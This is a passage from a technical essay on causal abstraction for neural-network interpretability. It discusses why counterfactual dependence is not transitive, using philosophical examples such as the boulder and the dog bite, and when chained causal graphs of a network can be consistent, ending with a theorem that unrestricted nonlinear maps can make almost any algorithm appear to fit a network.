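The patch to H₁ lowers K from 3 to 1, which alone would raise Y from 2 to 4. But the fall in H₁ also lowers Y by 2 through the direct arrow from H₁ to Y, so Y stays at 2.

C counterfactually depends on A in a given context if changing A to at least one other value would change C. The context is whatever comes from outside the model, which for a network is its input. A relation is transitive if it always passes along a chain, as "older than" does, and counterfactual dependence is not transitive. On the input (6, 1), the change in H₁ from 5 to 3 does not pass along the chain to Y, but Y still depends on H₁ because setting H₁ to 0 makes Y 0. If H₁ could never fall below 2, Y would not depend on it at all, though both links in the chain would remain.

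### The boulder and the dog bite

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Hitchcock (2001) writes this story as equations in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A is 1 if the boulder falls, B is 1 if the hiker ducks, and C is 1 if he survives. Each is 0 otherwise.

- B = A
- C = max(1 − A, B)

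The hiker survives if there is no boulder or if he ducks. In the story, all three variables are 1. If he had not ducked, C would have been max(0, 0) = 0, so his survival depends on his ducking. If the boulder had not fallen, he would not have ducked, so his ducking depends on the boulder. But without the boulder, C would still have been max(1, 0) = 1, so his survival does not depend on the boulder.

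The boulder affects the outcome by two routes, and the effects cancel. Without the duck, the boulder's fall changes C from 1 to 0, and the duck changes it back to 1. H₁ and K cancel in the same way in the table above, with effects of −2 and +2. Halpern gives an everyday case in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*. Hot weather raises the body's temperature, which sets off the cooling that returns it to normal, but nobody would say the hot weather caused the normal temperature.

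In Michael McDermott's example, dependence fails to pass along the chain for a different reason. A terrorist plans to press a detonator with his right hand, but a dog bites that hand, so he presses it with his left and the bomb explodes. Let A be 1 if the dog bites, B be 0 for no press, 1 for a right-handed press and 2 for a left-handed one, and C be 1 if the bomb explodes.

- B = 1 + A
- C = min(B, 1)

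Here B is 2 and C is 1. Without the bite, B would have been 1, so the press depends on the bite. With no press, C would have been 0, so the explosion depends on the press. But the bomb explodes with or without the bite, because the bite only changes which hand presses the button, and either hand sets off the bomb. There is only one route from A to C, so the effect isn't cancelled along another route. B varies with A, and C varies with B, but applying one equation after the other gives a constant, which Hitchcock calls a failure of composition.

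The difference between the two examples partly reflects the choice of variables. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, give each hand its own variable, with L = A for the left, R = 1 − A for the right and C = max(L, R), so the dog bite has two routes to C that cancel. Hitchcock rejects a model like this because it implies that, if the right hand had stayed idle and the dog had not bitten, the left hand would have stayed idle too, whereas a man determined to set off a bomb would have used one hand or the other. In a network, the analyst can settle such a question by running the edit. If L and R are two units that follow these equations, it is correct to put them either in one cell, which gives a failure of composition, or in separate cells, which gives a cancellation.

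Whether dependence passes along the chain also depends on which values A can take. Hitchcock considers a dog that might maul the terrorist so badly that he couldn't press anything. A then has a value that sets B to 0, so the explosion depends on what the dog does. Similarly, an experimenter who patches a unit with only a few source values may miss one that would have changed the output.

### Whether causation itself is transitive

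Philosophers agree that counterfactual dependence does not always pass along a chain, but they disagree about whether causation does. Most take causation to be a broader relation than dependence. David Lewis made causation transitive by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence connects them, even when the second does not depend on the first.

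Lewis needed chains of dependence to handle cases with a backup cause. In Hitchcock's version, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, yet the shot seems to be its cause. Lewis counts it as a cause because the bullet in flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet, since by then the supervisor has held her fire. The same reasoning makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Lewis accepted this, and suggested that people resist it because they confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did.

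Hall once called transitivity a "bedrock datum" about causation. Collins, Hall and Paul, in their survey *Counterfactuals and Causation*, consider that hasty, though they see why people want the principle. We often justify "c caused e" by naming something in between, and without transitivity we would have to check that each link is the kind that passes causation on. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, separates dependence from production, in which one event brings another about, and claims transitivity only for production. Ducking saves the hiker by preventing a collision that would have prevented his survival. For Hall this is dependence without production, so the boulder case is not a counterexample to the transitivity of production.

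L. A. Paul defends transitivity against the dog bite example by treating causes and effects as aspects of events. The bite caused the press to be left-handed, but the explosion happened because it was a press, so the two links share no middle term. This reply fits the dog bite well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it does not work for the boulder example.

Hitchcock thinks causation is not transitive and that we don't need transitivity to identify causes. He tests one route at a time by holding the variables on every other route at their actual values. With the supervisor's shot held at "no", the death depends on the trainee's shot, so the trainee is a cause without any appeal to a chain. The test finds no such route from the boulder to survival, because the direct route contains no variable to hold. If the analyst added a variable for whether the boulder is a meter from the hiker's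 head, the route through the hiker's ducking would pass the test. But the analyst would then have to ask what would happen if the boulder never fell and was near the hiker's head anyway, which Hitchcock dismisses as too far-fetched. The equivalent experiment is ordinary in a network, where path patching can send the new H₁ = 3 to K while Y still receives the old H₁ = 5, which makes Y = 4.

Beckers and Vennekens accept transitivity with a proviso. If A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C as long as the absence of A would not itself have contributed to C. A value contributes to an outcome if a chain of steps leads from one to the other, where each value in the chain belongs to a set of actual values that guarantees the next step but would not guarantee it without that value. The proviso excludes both the boulder and the bite, because without the boulder, its absence would have guaranteed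 the hiker's survival, and without the bite, the right hand would have pressed the button. Beckers and Vennekens also prove that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A exactly when the proviso holds.

Beckers and Vennekens's treatment of the assassins shows that the equations alone do not determine what causes what. If we add a variable for the trainee's bullet, the victim dies if there is a bullet or the supervisor shoots, there is a bullet if the trainee shoots, and the supervisor shoots only if the trainee does not. Apart from the variable names, these are the equations for the dog bite with separate hands. Yet most people judge that the trainee caused the death and the dog did not cause the explosion. Beckers and Vennekens attribute the difference to a suspicion that the supervisor might have missed, and they say that if she certainly would have hit, the trainee was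 not a cause. An analyst of a network can leave this dispute aside because patching measures dependence, which the equations fully determine.

### When dependence does chain

Halpern starts from a fixed context in which B depends on A and C depends on B, and asks what else would guarantee that C depends on A. His simplest answer uses default values, such as a billiard ball being at rest. If 0 stands for each variable's default, then C depends on A when C's actual value is not 0, setting A to 0 makes B 0, and setting both A and B to 0 makes C 0. The capped-distance network meets these conditions on the input (6, 1), where setting H₁ to 0 makes K 0, and setting both H₁ and K to 0 changes Y from 2 to 0.

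These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In another of Halpern's examples, a student's A+ gets her into Cornell, so she moves to Ithaca. With an A, she would have gone to a university in another city. Her move depends on her grade, though neither has an obvious default.

Halpern therefore allows any values a′, b′ and c′ in place of the defaults. Setting A to a′ must make B equal b′, setting A to a′ and B to b′ must make C equal c′, and c′ must differ from C's actual value. He proves that these conditions are both sufficient and necessary. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), which applies Halpern's results to neural networks, correctly calls them necessary and sufficient. That description would be wrong for the version with defaults.

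The general version of the conditions is necessary because it is equivalent to its conclusion, that C depends on A. Setting A to a′ already gives B the value b′, so also setting B to b′ changes nothing. The conditions therefore require only that some value of A would change C, which is what "C depends on A" means. Checking them can show that dependence passes along a chain, but not why it does.

Halpern's other set of conditions is more informative:

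- A can produce every value of B in the given context.
- B lies on every causal path from A to C.

To see why these conditions are sufficient, suppose that setting B to b′ would change C. By the first condition, some value of A produces b′. By the second, A can affect C only through B, so setting A to that value changes C in the same way.

| Chain | A can produce every value of B | B is on every path | C depends on A |
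|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder, duck, survival | Yes | No | No |
| Bite, press, explosion | No | Yes | No |
| Grade, university, city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H₁, K, Y on the input (6, 1) | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row shows that these conditions are not necessary. Several paths allow effects to cancel but do not make them cancel.

The proof uses the first condition for only one value of B. So if B is a bottleneck, meaning that it lies on every path from A to C, then C depends on A exactly when A can produce some value of B that changes C. This always holds when B depends on A and has only two values, but it can fail in a network, where activations usually have many values.

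### Mueller's argument about networks

Mueller argues that dependence will usually fail to chain in neural networks, for these reasons:

- Either of Halpern's last two sets of conditions would guarantee that dependence chains.
- The general set is unlikely to hold, because many neurons influence B at once, so A alone will seldom determine B's value.
- The set that requires a bottleneck is unlikely to hold, because if B is one of n neurons in a layer between A and C, there are n paths through that layer. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C.
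- We should therefore assume that dependence does not chain unless B is a bottleneck, and we have no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features.

A need not determine B alone, because Halpern's context also fixes the network's input. With the input fixed, any neuron that A does not affect keeps its value, and A determines the values of the rest. Each value of A therefore gives B exactly one value, however many other neurons feed into B.

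The claim about paths is true. With 768 neurons per layer, one intervening layer gives 768 paths, and two give 589,824. But the absence of a bottleneck does not show that dependence fails. In a linear network, the effect of A on C is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the weights along each path. This sum is zero only if the terms cancel exactly, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn at random from a continuous range. ReLU units can produce exact zeros over a whole range of values, as K does when it holds Y at 2, but having more paths does not make this more likely.

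When many paths connect A to C, the effect along any one of them is a poor guide to the total effect. Suppose 768 paths have equally strong effects with random signs. The total is then typically about √768, or 28, times as large as the effect along one path. The path through B contributes so little that its effect and the total have opposite signs nearly half the time. An experimenter who multiplied the effect of A on B by the effect of B on C would therefore learn almost nothing about A's total effect on C.

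Mueller argues that these problems arise in continuous networks, where effects come in degrees, as well as with yes-or-no events. A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has little effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels B's contribution. For example, suppose a unit increase in A raises B by 2, and a unit increase in B raises the output by 3. The path through B then contributes 6, but if A's other paths contribute −5.9, the total effect is only 0.1.

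He adds that researchers often keep only effects above some threshold, which turns a continuous graph back into a yes-or-no one. Dependence can then fail to pass along a chain even when there is only one path and no effects cancel. If a unit change in A moves B by 0.6, and a unit change in B moves C by 0.6, both links pass a threshold of 0.5, but the effect of A on C is only 0.36 and falls below it.

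This reply is stronger than the original argument, but it supports a different conclusion. It shows that large effects on neighboring components do not imply a large effect from one end of the chain to the other, but not that the end-to-end effect is usually zero. The weaker conclusion is enough to justify Mueller's practical advice to read each arrow as a claim about its own two endpoints.

### Why a bottleneck is not enough

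Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive where they pass through a transformer's entire residual vector, which is a bottleneck because it carries everything that one layer passes to the next. If the model processes several words, the bottleneck has to include the vectors for all of them, because attention heads move information between words.

Suppose the vector has two coordinates, B = (b₁, b₂). A sets b₁, another part of the network sets b₂, and C copies b₂. If A changes from 3 to 7 while b₂ is 4, B changes from (3, 4) to (7, 4), but C stays at 4. B depends on A, and C depends on B because changing b₂ would change C. In a graph that treats B as one variable, every path from A to C passes through B, yet C does not depend on A.

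In this example, A changes the vector in a way that does not affect C, just as the dog bite changed which hand pressed the button. The example violates Halpern's requirement about the values that A can produce, because A can never change b₂. Elsewhere, Mueller allows an inference along a chain if B is a bottleneck "and/or" A can determine it. The two-coordinate example shows that being a bottleneck is not enough, and the boulder example shows that A's ability to determine B is not enough either.

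In larger vectors, the outcome is usually a matter of degree. Suppose A adds a multiple a of a fixed vector w to the residual vector, and C is the dot product of the result with a fixed vector r:

B = h + aw, and C = r·B = r·h + a(r·w).

A unit increase in A therefore changes C by r·w. B depends on A if w is not zero, and C depends on B if r is not zero, but C depends on A only if r·w is not zero. In the two-coordinate example, w is (1, 0) and r is (0, 1), so r·w is 0. For a nonlinear network, w is how fast each coordinate of B changes with A, and r is how fast C changes with each coordinate of B. The same formula then gives the effect of a very small change in A.

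The effect of w on C is |r||w| times the cosine of the angle between w and r, so a vector of the same length as w has the largest effect, |r||w|, when it points along r. We can choose the axes so that r points along the first one. If w has length 1, the cosine is then its first coordinate. If w also has a random direction in n dimensions, the squares of its coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average, 1/n, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√n.

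GPT-2 Small has a residual vector with 768 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and r is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, and lies between −0.07 and 0.07 about 95% of the time. If r has length 1 and A moves the vector by a distance of 10 in a random direction, C typically changes by about 0.36. A move of the same size along r would change C by 10. In Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016. A random direction has probability zero of being exactly perpendicular to r, so C would nearly always depend on A, but usually only weakly.

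The dot product also connects this case to Mueller's count of paths, because it is the sum r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + …, with one term for each coordinate that A might act through. Treating the whole vector as B puts all these paths inside one variable, but their effects can still cancel.

Directions in a trained network need not behave like random ones. Gradient descent changes w by a multiple of r, and r by a multiple of a vector that includes aw. If a stronger response to A in C would reduce the training error, these changes tend to turn the two directions towards each other. If A's signal makes C less accurate, they can turn the directions apart until A's effect on C is close to zero or reverses. Training can therefore give some pairs of components cosines far above 0.036 and others cosines far below it.

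Trained activations may also occupy far fewer dimensions than the vector has. If r and w both lie in the same 10-dimensional subspace but are otherwise random, their typical cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If they lie in perpendicular subspaces, their cosine is 0.

Even then, A may have a small effect on C, because transformers rescale the residual vector to a standard size before most components use it. Suppose C is b₂ divided by the length of B. If B = (3, 4), its length is 5 and C is 0.8. If A changes b₁ to 0, the length falls to 4 and C rises to 1, though b₂ has not changed.

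Interpretability researchers usually build their proposed chains from components with large measured effects, so these chains are not a random sample. For a given pair, an experimenter can calculate r·w from the network's weights instead of assuming a typical value. If other components lie between the two, the experimenter must add their contributions. Patching A and measuring C directly includes them all.

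## When non-transitivity rules out a high-level graph

A causal graph can have arrows from A to B and from B to C even though changing A does not change C. This is usually consistent, because the graph's equations determine how the effects combine. But if B has only two values and carries all of A's effect, no graph of that shape can match the network.

### Graphs that contain broken chains

The boulder story's equations, B = A and C = max(1 − A, B), give C a definite value under every intervention. If three cells of a network followed these equations, the boulder graph would describe them exactly and correctly predict the non-transitivity.

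Halpern has a medical example with the same structure. Billy is in hospital with a serious but nonfatal disease. Monday's doctor treats him, and Tuesday's doctor would have treated him only if Monday's had not. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal.

| Monday's dose | Tuesday's dose | Billy on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fine |
| No | Yes | Fine |
| Yes | Yes | Dead |
| No | No | Sick |

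The first row is what happens. Tuesday's inaction depends on Monday's treatment, and Billy's survival depends on Tuesday's inaction, since a second dose would have killed him. But his survival does not depend on Monday's treatment, because without it the second row would have happened, and he survives in that row too. The four rows are compatible with each other.

A may have no effect on C even when the graph contains a path from A to C. Each arrow requires an effect under at least one setting of the other variables, but the arrows along a path may need different settings, so their effects may never occur together. Missing arrows and missing paths are more informative. If no path leads from A to C, no change to A can affect C under any setting.

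### Faithfulness in the statistical sense

So far, "faithful" has described a graph whose predictions match the network for every intervention it covers. Statisticians use the word differently. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines made statistical faithfulness a standard assumption for inferring causal graphs from data in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*.

*Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2023) explains faithfulness together with its converse, the Markov property. Roughly, a set of variables separates two others in a graph if it blocks every path between them. Under the Markov property, two variables separated by a set are independent once the values in that set are known. Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to come from a separation in the graph.

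The boulder graph violates statistical faithfulness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the boulder falls. The hiker survives every time, so survival (C) is independent of both the boulder falling (A) and the hiker ducking (B), even though the graph has arrows from both to C. An algorithm that infers arrows from statistical dependence would leave C unconnected. Yet the graph correctly predicts that C becomes 0 if the boulder falls and someone stops the hiker from ducking.

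Even plain copying violates statistical faithfulness. If B = A and C = B, then knowing C fixes the values of both A and B, so A and B are independent given C despite the arrow between them. Neural networks are deterministic and often carry information forward unchanged, so requiring faithfulness would rule out many correct graphs of them. The assumption is useful to people who can only observe a system, but interpretability researchers can intervene on the network instead.

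### Misleading paths in merged graphs

Merging variables can create new paths. *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, by Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, studies graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. They draw an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second, and they reject groupings that produce a loop. Merging H₁ with Y in the capped-distance network would produce one.

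If the grouped graph has no loops, Anand and colleagues prove that some causal model over the groups agrees with the original on every question about whole groups, including questions about what would have happened. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026) builds such a model by replacing a group with a vector of its members and rewriting the equations to match. This merges no values, so it cannot violate the invariance condition.

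The drawing loses information, however. Anand and colleagues prove that a separation between groups also holds between their members, but a connection may not. Wahl and colleagues apply the same distinction to causes. One group is an apparent cause of another if a path of arrows leads from it to the other in the merged graph, and a true cause if such a path also exists among the members. In the two-coordinate example, A sets b₁ and C copies b₂. The merged graph is A → B → C, but no path among the members leads from A to C, so A is only an apparent cause of C.

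A single arrow between groups always indicates a true cause, because it stands for an arrow between two members. Wahl and colleagues give a sufficient condition for longer paths in loop-free graphs to indicate true causes as well. Each member with an arrow from the previous group must either have an arrow to the next group or lead, through arrows inside its own group, to a member that has one. In the two-coordinate example, adding an arrow from b₁ to b₂ would meet this condition.

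Grouping can also change whether a graph is statistically faithful. The two-coordinate example is faithful before merging if b₂ varies independently of A, but not afterwards, because the merged graph has a path between A and C even though they are independent. Putting every variable into one group makes any graph faithful, since no independence is left. *Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups* (2015) treats faithfulness between groups as a separate assumption that neither implies ordinary faithfulness nor follows from it. According to Wahl and colleagues, grouping often breaks faithfulness in simulations with sparse random graphs but rarely in those with dense ones.

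Because neural networks are usually dense, most coordinates of a layer's activation vector receive input from an earlier component and send output to a later one. Most apparent causes are therefore also true causes in this sense. But a true cause need not have any effect. For example, the boulder is a true cause of the hiker's survival because an arrow joins them directly.

The distinction also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and describe the two-coordinate vector by u₁ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and u₂ = (b₂ − b₁)/√2. Raising b₁ by 1 raises u₁ by 1/√2 and lowers u₂ by the same amount. Since C = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, the path through u₁ adds ½ to C and the path through u₂ subtracts ½. The rotation therefore turns A from an apparent cause of C into a true cause whose effects cancel, even though the network has not changed.

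### Two-valued chains cannot break

Suppose a researcher proposes a chain A → B → C of yes-or-no variables. Everything outside the chain is fixed, including the network's input, and B is a bottleneck. Then B = f(A) and C = g(B) for some functions f and g.

A function from two values to two values is constant, copies its argument, or flips it. If changing A changes B = f(A), and changing B changes C = g(B), then f and g each copy or flip. Their composition also copies or flips, so changing A must change C.

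A researcher can therefore refute the chain with three patches on one input. If patching A changes the value of B, patching B changes the value of C, and the same patch to A leaves C unchanged, then no equations will make the two-valued chain match the network. Only B needs to have two values, because any change in A that switches B's value still changes C, even if A and C have more than two values. Transitivity also holds in a longer chain if every intermediate variable has two values, because the same argument applies at each step.

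A badly placed threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose B is a single unit that the researcher counts as "on" when its activation exceeds 0.5, but C changes from 0 to 1 only when that activation exceeds 0.8. Changing A raises B's activation from 0.4 to 0.6, which turns B on but leaves C at 0. Patching in an activation of 1 from another run changes C to 1.

The researcher could try to repair the chain by merging the three activations differently. There are only three ways to sort them into two classes:

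| Activations merged | Does A change B? | Does B determine C? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 and 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, the merged class contains one activation that gives C = 0 and another that gives C = 1, which violates the invariance condition. In the last row, the graph is consistent, but A no longer has an arrow to B.

One solution is to give B a third value. If 0.4 is "off", 0.6 is "weak" and 1 is "strong", then A changes B from off to weak, and C is 1 only when B is strong. This graph is consistent and contains a broken chain. A broken chain through a bottleneck always needs at least three values of B: two that A can produce, which have the same effect on C, and one that has a different effect.

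Splitting B into separate variables can also work. If A changes one part of B's cell and a different part changes C, as in the two-coordinate example, giving each part its own variable removes the path from A to C. The unit with activations 0.4, 0.6 and 1 cannot be split this way because an experimenter cannot set "above 0.5" and "above 0.8" independently.

If A affects C by a route outside B, the researcher can add a direct arrow from A to C. *Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) discusses Michael McDermott's game, in which two players each have a switch and a third player gets a shock if both switches are in the same position. The second player always copies the first. Changing the first move changes the second, and changing the second move alone would prevent the shock. But changing the first move does not prevent the shock, because the second player copies the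 change. All the variables have two values, and the graph is consistent because both switches have arrows to the shock.

A direct arrow from A to C can be tested by holding B's whole cell fixed and changing A. The arrow belongs in the graph only if C changes for some setting of the cell. In the threshold example C never changes under this test, so a direct arrow cannot make the two-valued graph consistent.

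### Links that hold on different inputs

The proof requires both links to hold on the same input. Suppose B and C also depend on a feature u of the prompt, which is 0 or 1:

- B = min(A, u)
- C = min(B, 1 − u)

| Prompt | A changes B | B changes C | A changes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | Yes | No | No |
| u = 0 | No | Yes | No |

The graph has arrows from A to B, from B to C, and from u to both B and C. Every variable has two values, every path from A to C passes through B, and the equations are exact. A researcher who tested the effect of A on B with one prompt and the effect of B on C with another would find both effects but no effect of A on C, and would be wrong to reject the graph for that reason.

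Meliou and colleagues prove a version of the chain result that allows for some changes in the surroundings. This version requires every path from an ancestor of B to a descendant of B to pass through B. This example doesn't meet that condition, because u reaches C directly.

They grade each cause by its responsibility, 1/(s + 1), where s is the smallest number of other inputs that must be flipped before the effect depends on the cause. These flips must not change the effect by themselves. If the two links need s₁ and s₂ flips, the whole chain needs s₁ + s₂. With one flip for each link, both links have responsibility ½ and the chain has ⅓. If neither link needs a flip, both links and the chain have responsibility 1, which is the two-valued result above. A transformer will rarely meet the condition on paths, because the prompt reaches later layers by many routes that avoid B.

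The chain result also has a probabilistic form, which matters when researchers report how often a patch works. In *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity*, Eells and Sober (1983) proved that a causal chain from A to B to C is transitive if B screens off A from C, meaning that once B is known, A makes no further difference to the probability of C.

If B has two values, the effects then multiply. Let p be the amount by which A raises the probability that B = 1, and q the amount by which B raises the probability that C = 1. For either value of A, the probability that C = 1 is its probability when B = 0, plus q times the probability that B = 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 therefore raises the probability that C = 1 by pq. This is zero only if p or q is zero, but it can be small enough to miss. If p and q are both 0.3, the increase is only 0.09.

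For effects measured by patching, the formula also requires that nothing else influence both B and C. Suppose u is 1 on half the prompts, so that A changes B on one half and B changes C on the other half. The formula predicts an effect of 0.25, but the actual effect is zero. Average success rates over a set of prompts therefore cannot refute a two-valued chain by themselves. The researcher has to find a single prompt on which both links hold but changing A does not change C.

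### Three ways to merge two coordinates

When B's cell has several parts, whether the graph is consistent depends on what the analyst keeps. Suppose each coordinate in the two-coordinate example is either 0 or 1.

| b₁ | b₂ | C | B keeps both | B keeps b₂ | B keeps the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

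The high-level graph A → B → C is consistent if B keeps both coordinates. B then has four values, and C equals the second coordinate. The path from A to C is misleading because A has no effect on C, but every prediction is correct.

Keeping only b₂ works too. Changing A no longer changes B, so the graph has no arrow from A to B and no longer suggests that A influences C.

Keeping only the sum b₁ + b₂ fails, because a sum of 1 could mean (1, 0), which gives C = 0, or (0, 1), which gives C = 1. Adding an arrow from A to C doesn't fix this. Since b₁ normally equals A, C would be computed as the sum minus A. But if A is 0 and an experimenter sets the cell to (1, 0), this formula gives 1 while the network gives 0. The weighted sum b₁ + 2b₂ would work, because it has a different value for each of the four settings.

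Keeping only b₂ gives the coarsest consistent merge, and in a pure chain, the coarsest merge always removes broken links. If C depends only on B, the coarsest merge gives B exactly one value for each value of C that B can produce. Any change in A that changes B must then change C. Such a chain can break only if B distinguishes settings that have the same effect on C.

Sometimes B must preserve those distinctions for another purpose. If a second output copies b₁, the graph must keep both coordinates to predict it, and the misleading path from A to C returns. The analyst can avoid the path by giving b₁ and b₂ separate nodes, but this makes the graph larger.

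### Arrows with no total effect

The boulder graph is correct, but it becomes inconsistent if a researcher deletes the arrow from A to C because patching A did not change C.

| Boulder (A) | Duck (B) | Survival (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show what happens with and without the boulder, and the last two require an intervention on B. The total effect of A on C is zero because C = 1 in both of the first two rows. The graph still needs the direct arrow from A to C. Without it, C would have to be a function of B alone, but B = 0 gives C = 1 in the second row and C = 0 in the third. Removing the arrow would also leave a chain of two-valued variables, in which transitivity cannot fail.

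The same mistake is possible in the capped-distance network, where patching H₁ from 5 to 3 left Y at 2. The graph still needs the arrow from H₁ to Y because K alone doesn't determine Y. K is 1 both after that patch, when Y is 2, and after patching only K, when Y is 4.

We can delete an arrow from A to C only if changing A leaves C the same under every setting of C's other parents. When the hiker stands upright, removing the boulder changes C from 0 to 1, so the arrow has to stay.

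The arrow from the boulder (A) to the hiker's survival (C) is unnecessary only if the graph leaves out the duck (B) and nobody intervenes on B. Substituting B = A into the equation for C gives max(1 − A, A), which is always 1, so a graph with only the boulder and the hiker's survival is correct without any arrow. Adding the duck requires three arrows.

### Sameness within a tolerance

Merging settings raises a different problem with transitivity. Trained networks rarely give exactly equal outputs for two different activations, so a researcher may treat two settings as the same if their effects differ by no more than some tolerance. This relation is not transitive, because A can be within the tolerance of B, and B within the tolerance of C, while A and C differ by more than the tolerance.

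Suppose three settings of a cell have activations 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the output equals the activation, and the tolerance is 1. The first and second settings match, as do the second and third, because each pair differs by 0.6. But the first and third differ by 1.2, so they do not match. A high-level variable requires sorting the settings into non-overlapping classes, and no such sorting is consistent with all three comparisons. Putting all the settings in one class merges 0 with 1.2, while any other sorting separates at least one matching pair.

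When there are many settings, merging every matching pair can put settings with very different outputs in the same class. For example, if the activations run from 0 to 12 in steps of 0.6, each matches the next, so they all end up in one class, even though the outputs for the first and last differ by 12.

Fixed bins avoid this. If one class covers activations from 0 up to but not including 1, and the next covers those from 1 up to but not including 2, then any two settings in a class differ by less than 1. But nearby activations such as 0.99 and 1.01 can fall into different classes.

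Even then, the graph may not be consistent from one layer to the next. Suppose the next unit multiplies the activation by 3, and the researcher also sorts its values into bins of width 1. The activations 0 and 0.6 share a bin, but they lead to 0 and 1.8, which fall in different bins. To satisfy the invariance condition, the first unit's bins must be a third as wide. Each further layer that triples its input divides the required width by 3 again, so after five such layers, the first unit's bins must be 1/243 as wide as the last unit's.

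Exact sameness in every context is transitive, so the classes in the coarsest merge never overlap. Exact sameness is easier to find when comparing only the model's top answer instead of its exact probabilities, because two runs either give the same answer or do not.

But the researcher must compare every pair in the same contexts. Suppose three settings give these answers in two contexts:

| Setting | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
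|---|---|---|
| s | Yes | No |
| s′ | Yes | Yes |
| s″ | No | Yes |

A researcher who compared s with s′ only in context 1, and s′ with s″ only in context 2, would find two matches. But s and s″ produce different answers in both contexts, so they can't belong to the same class. Any method that sorts inputs by the results of interchange interventions can group them wrongly in this way if it tests different pairs under different conditions.

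## Why an unrestricted search always finds a graph

The compare-and-select graph of the maximum network gave the wrong output whenever a patch from another input changed the pair (H₁, H₂). Those patches copied H₁ and H₂ but left the third unit, S, unchanged. The same graph can pass every test if the analyst may first apply any one-to-one function to all three units and then patch one of the resulting coordinates.

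With (1, 2) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, the graph's output is 1. To match it, the analyst needs a function that translates the patched coordinates back to activations such as (0.5, 0.5, 1), from which the network computes ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1. No input produces those activations, and the analyst chooses them only because they make the network's output match the graph's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an analyst can do this for nearly any network and any algorithm that performs the same task.

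### Building the map

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, H₁ and H₂, that copy them. It outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.5, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". The algorithm we want to match first computes V, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and then outputs "true" if x₁ is 1 and V is 0. The algorithm gives the same output as the network for all four pairs of input values, although nothing in the network compares x₁ with x₂.

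The proof's method, applied to this network, goes as follows:

1. Give each of the four hidden states two new coordinates, p and q, and make each coordinate different for every input. Here both simply number the inputs.
2. Let p be the cell for V, and read V from it with a lookup table.
3. List the pairs that patching V can produce. A patch takes p from the source and q from the base, so there are 16 pairs. In four of them the source and base are the same input. The other 12 correspond to no input.
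4. Translate each of the 12 new pairs back to an unused hidden state for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.
5. Match up the remaining points of the plane in any one-to-one way.

| Input | p | q | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For example, patching V from (0, 0) into (1, 0) gives p = 1 and q = 3. The algorithm then has x₁ = 1 and V = 0, so it answers "true", and the analyst can translate the pair back to the hidden state (2, 1), where H₁ + H₂ is 3. The algorithm answers "true" for three of the new pairs, which the analyst can translate to (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3). It answers "false" for the other nine, which the analyst can translate to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on. The network and the algorithm now agree on all 16 patches.

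The method works because different inputs produce different hidden states. Since p identifies the input, the lookup table can assign any label to that input, whether or not the network computes that label. If two inputs produced the same hidden state, they would have the same value of p, so the table would have to give them the same label.

In a deeper network, the proof repeats these steps from the first layer to the last. Each layer has one coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables in that layer, plus at least one spare coordinate that no patch changes. The spare coordinate has a different value for every state that reaches the layer, so it preserves the values of all earlier variables.

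### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for some setting of the activations.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with one unit per variable in the right order and a spare unit in each layer.
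- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

The third assumption ensures that step 4 has enough hidden states to choose from. If an answer clearly wins at one setting, it also wins at all settings close enough to it. These settings provide uncountably many hidden states, while patches can produce only countably many new combinations.

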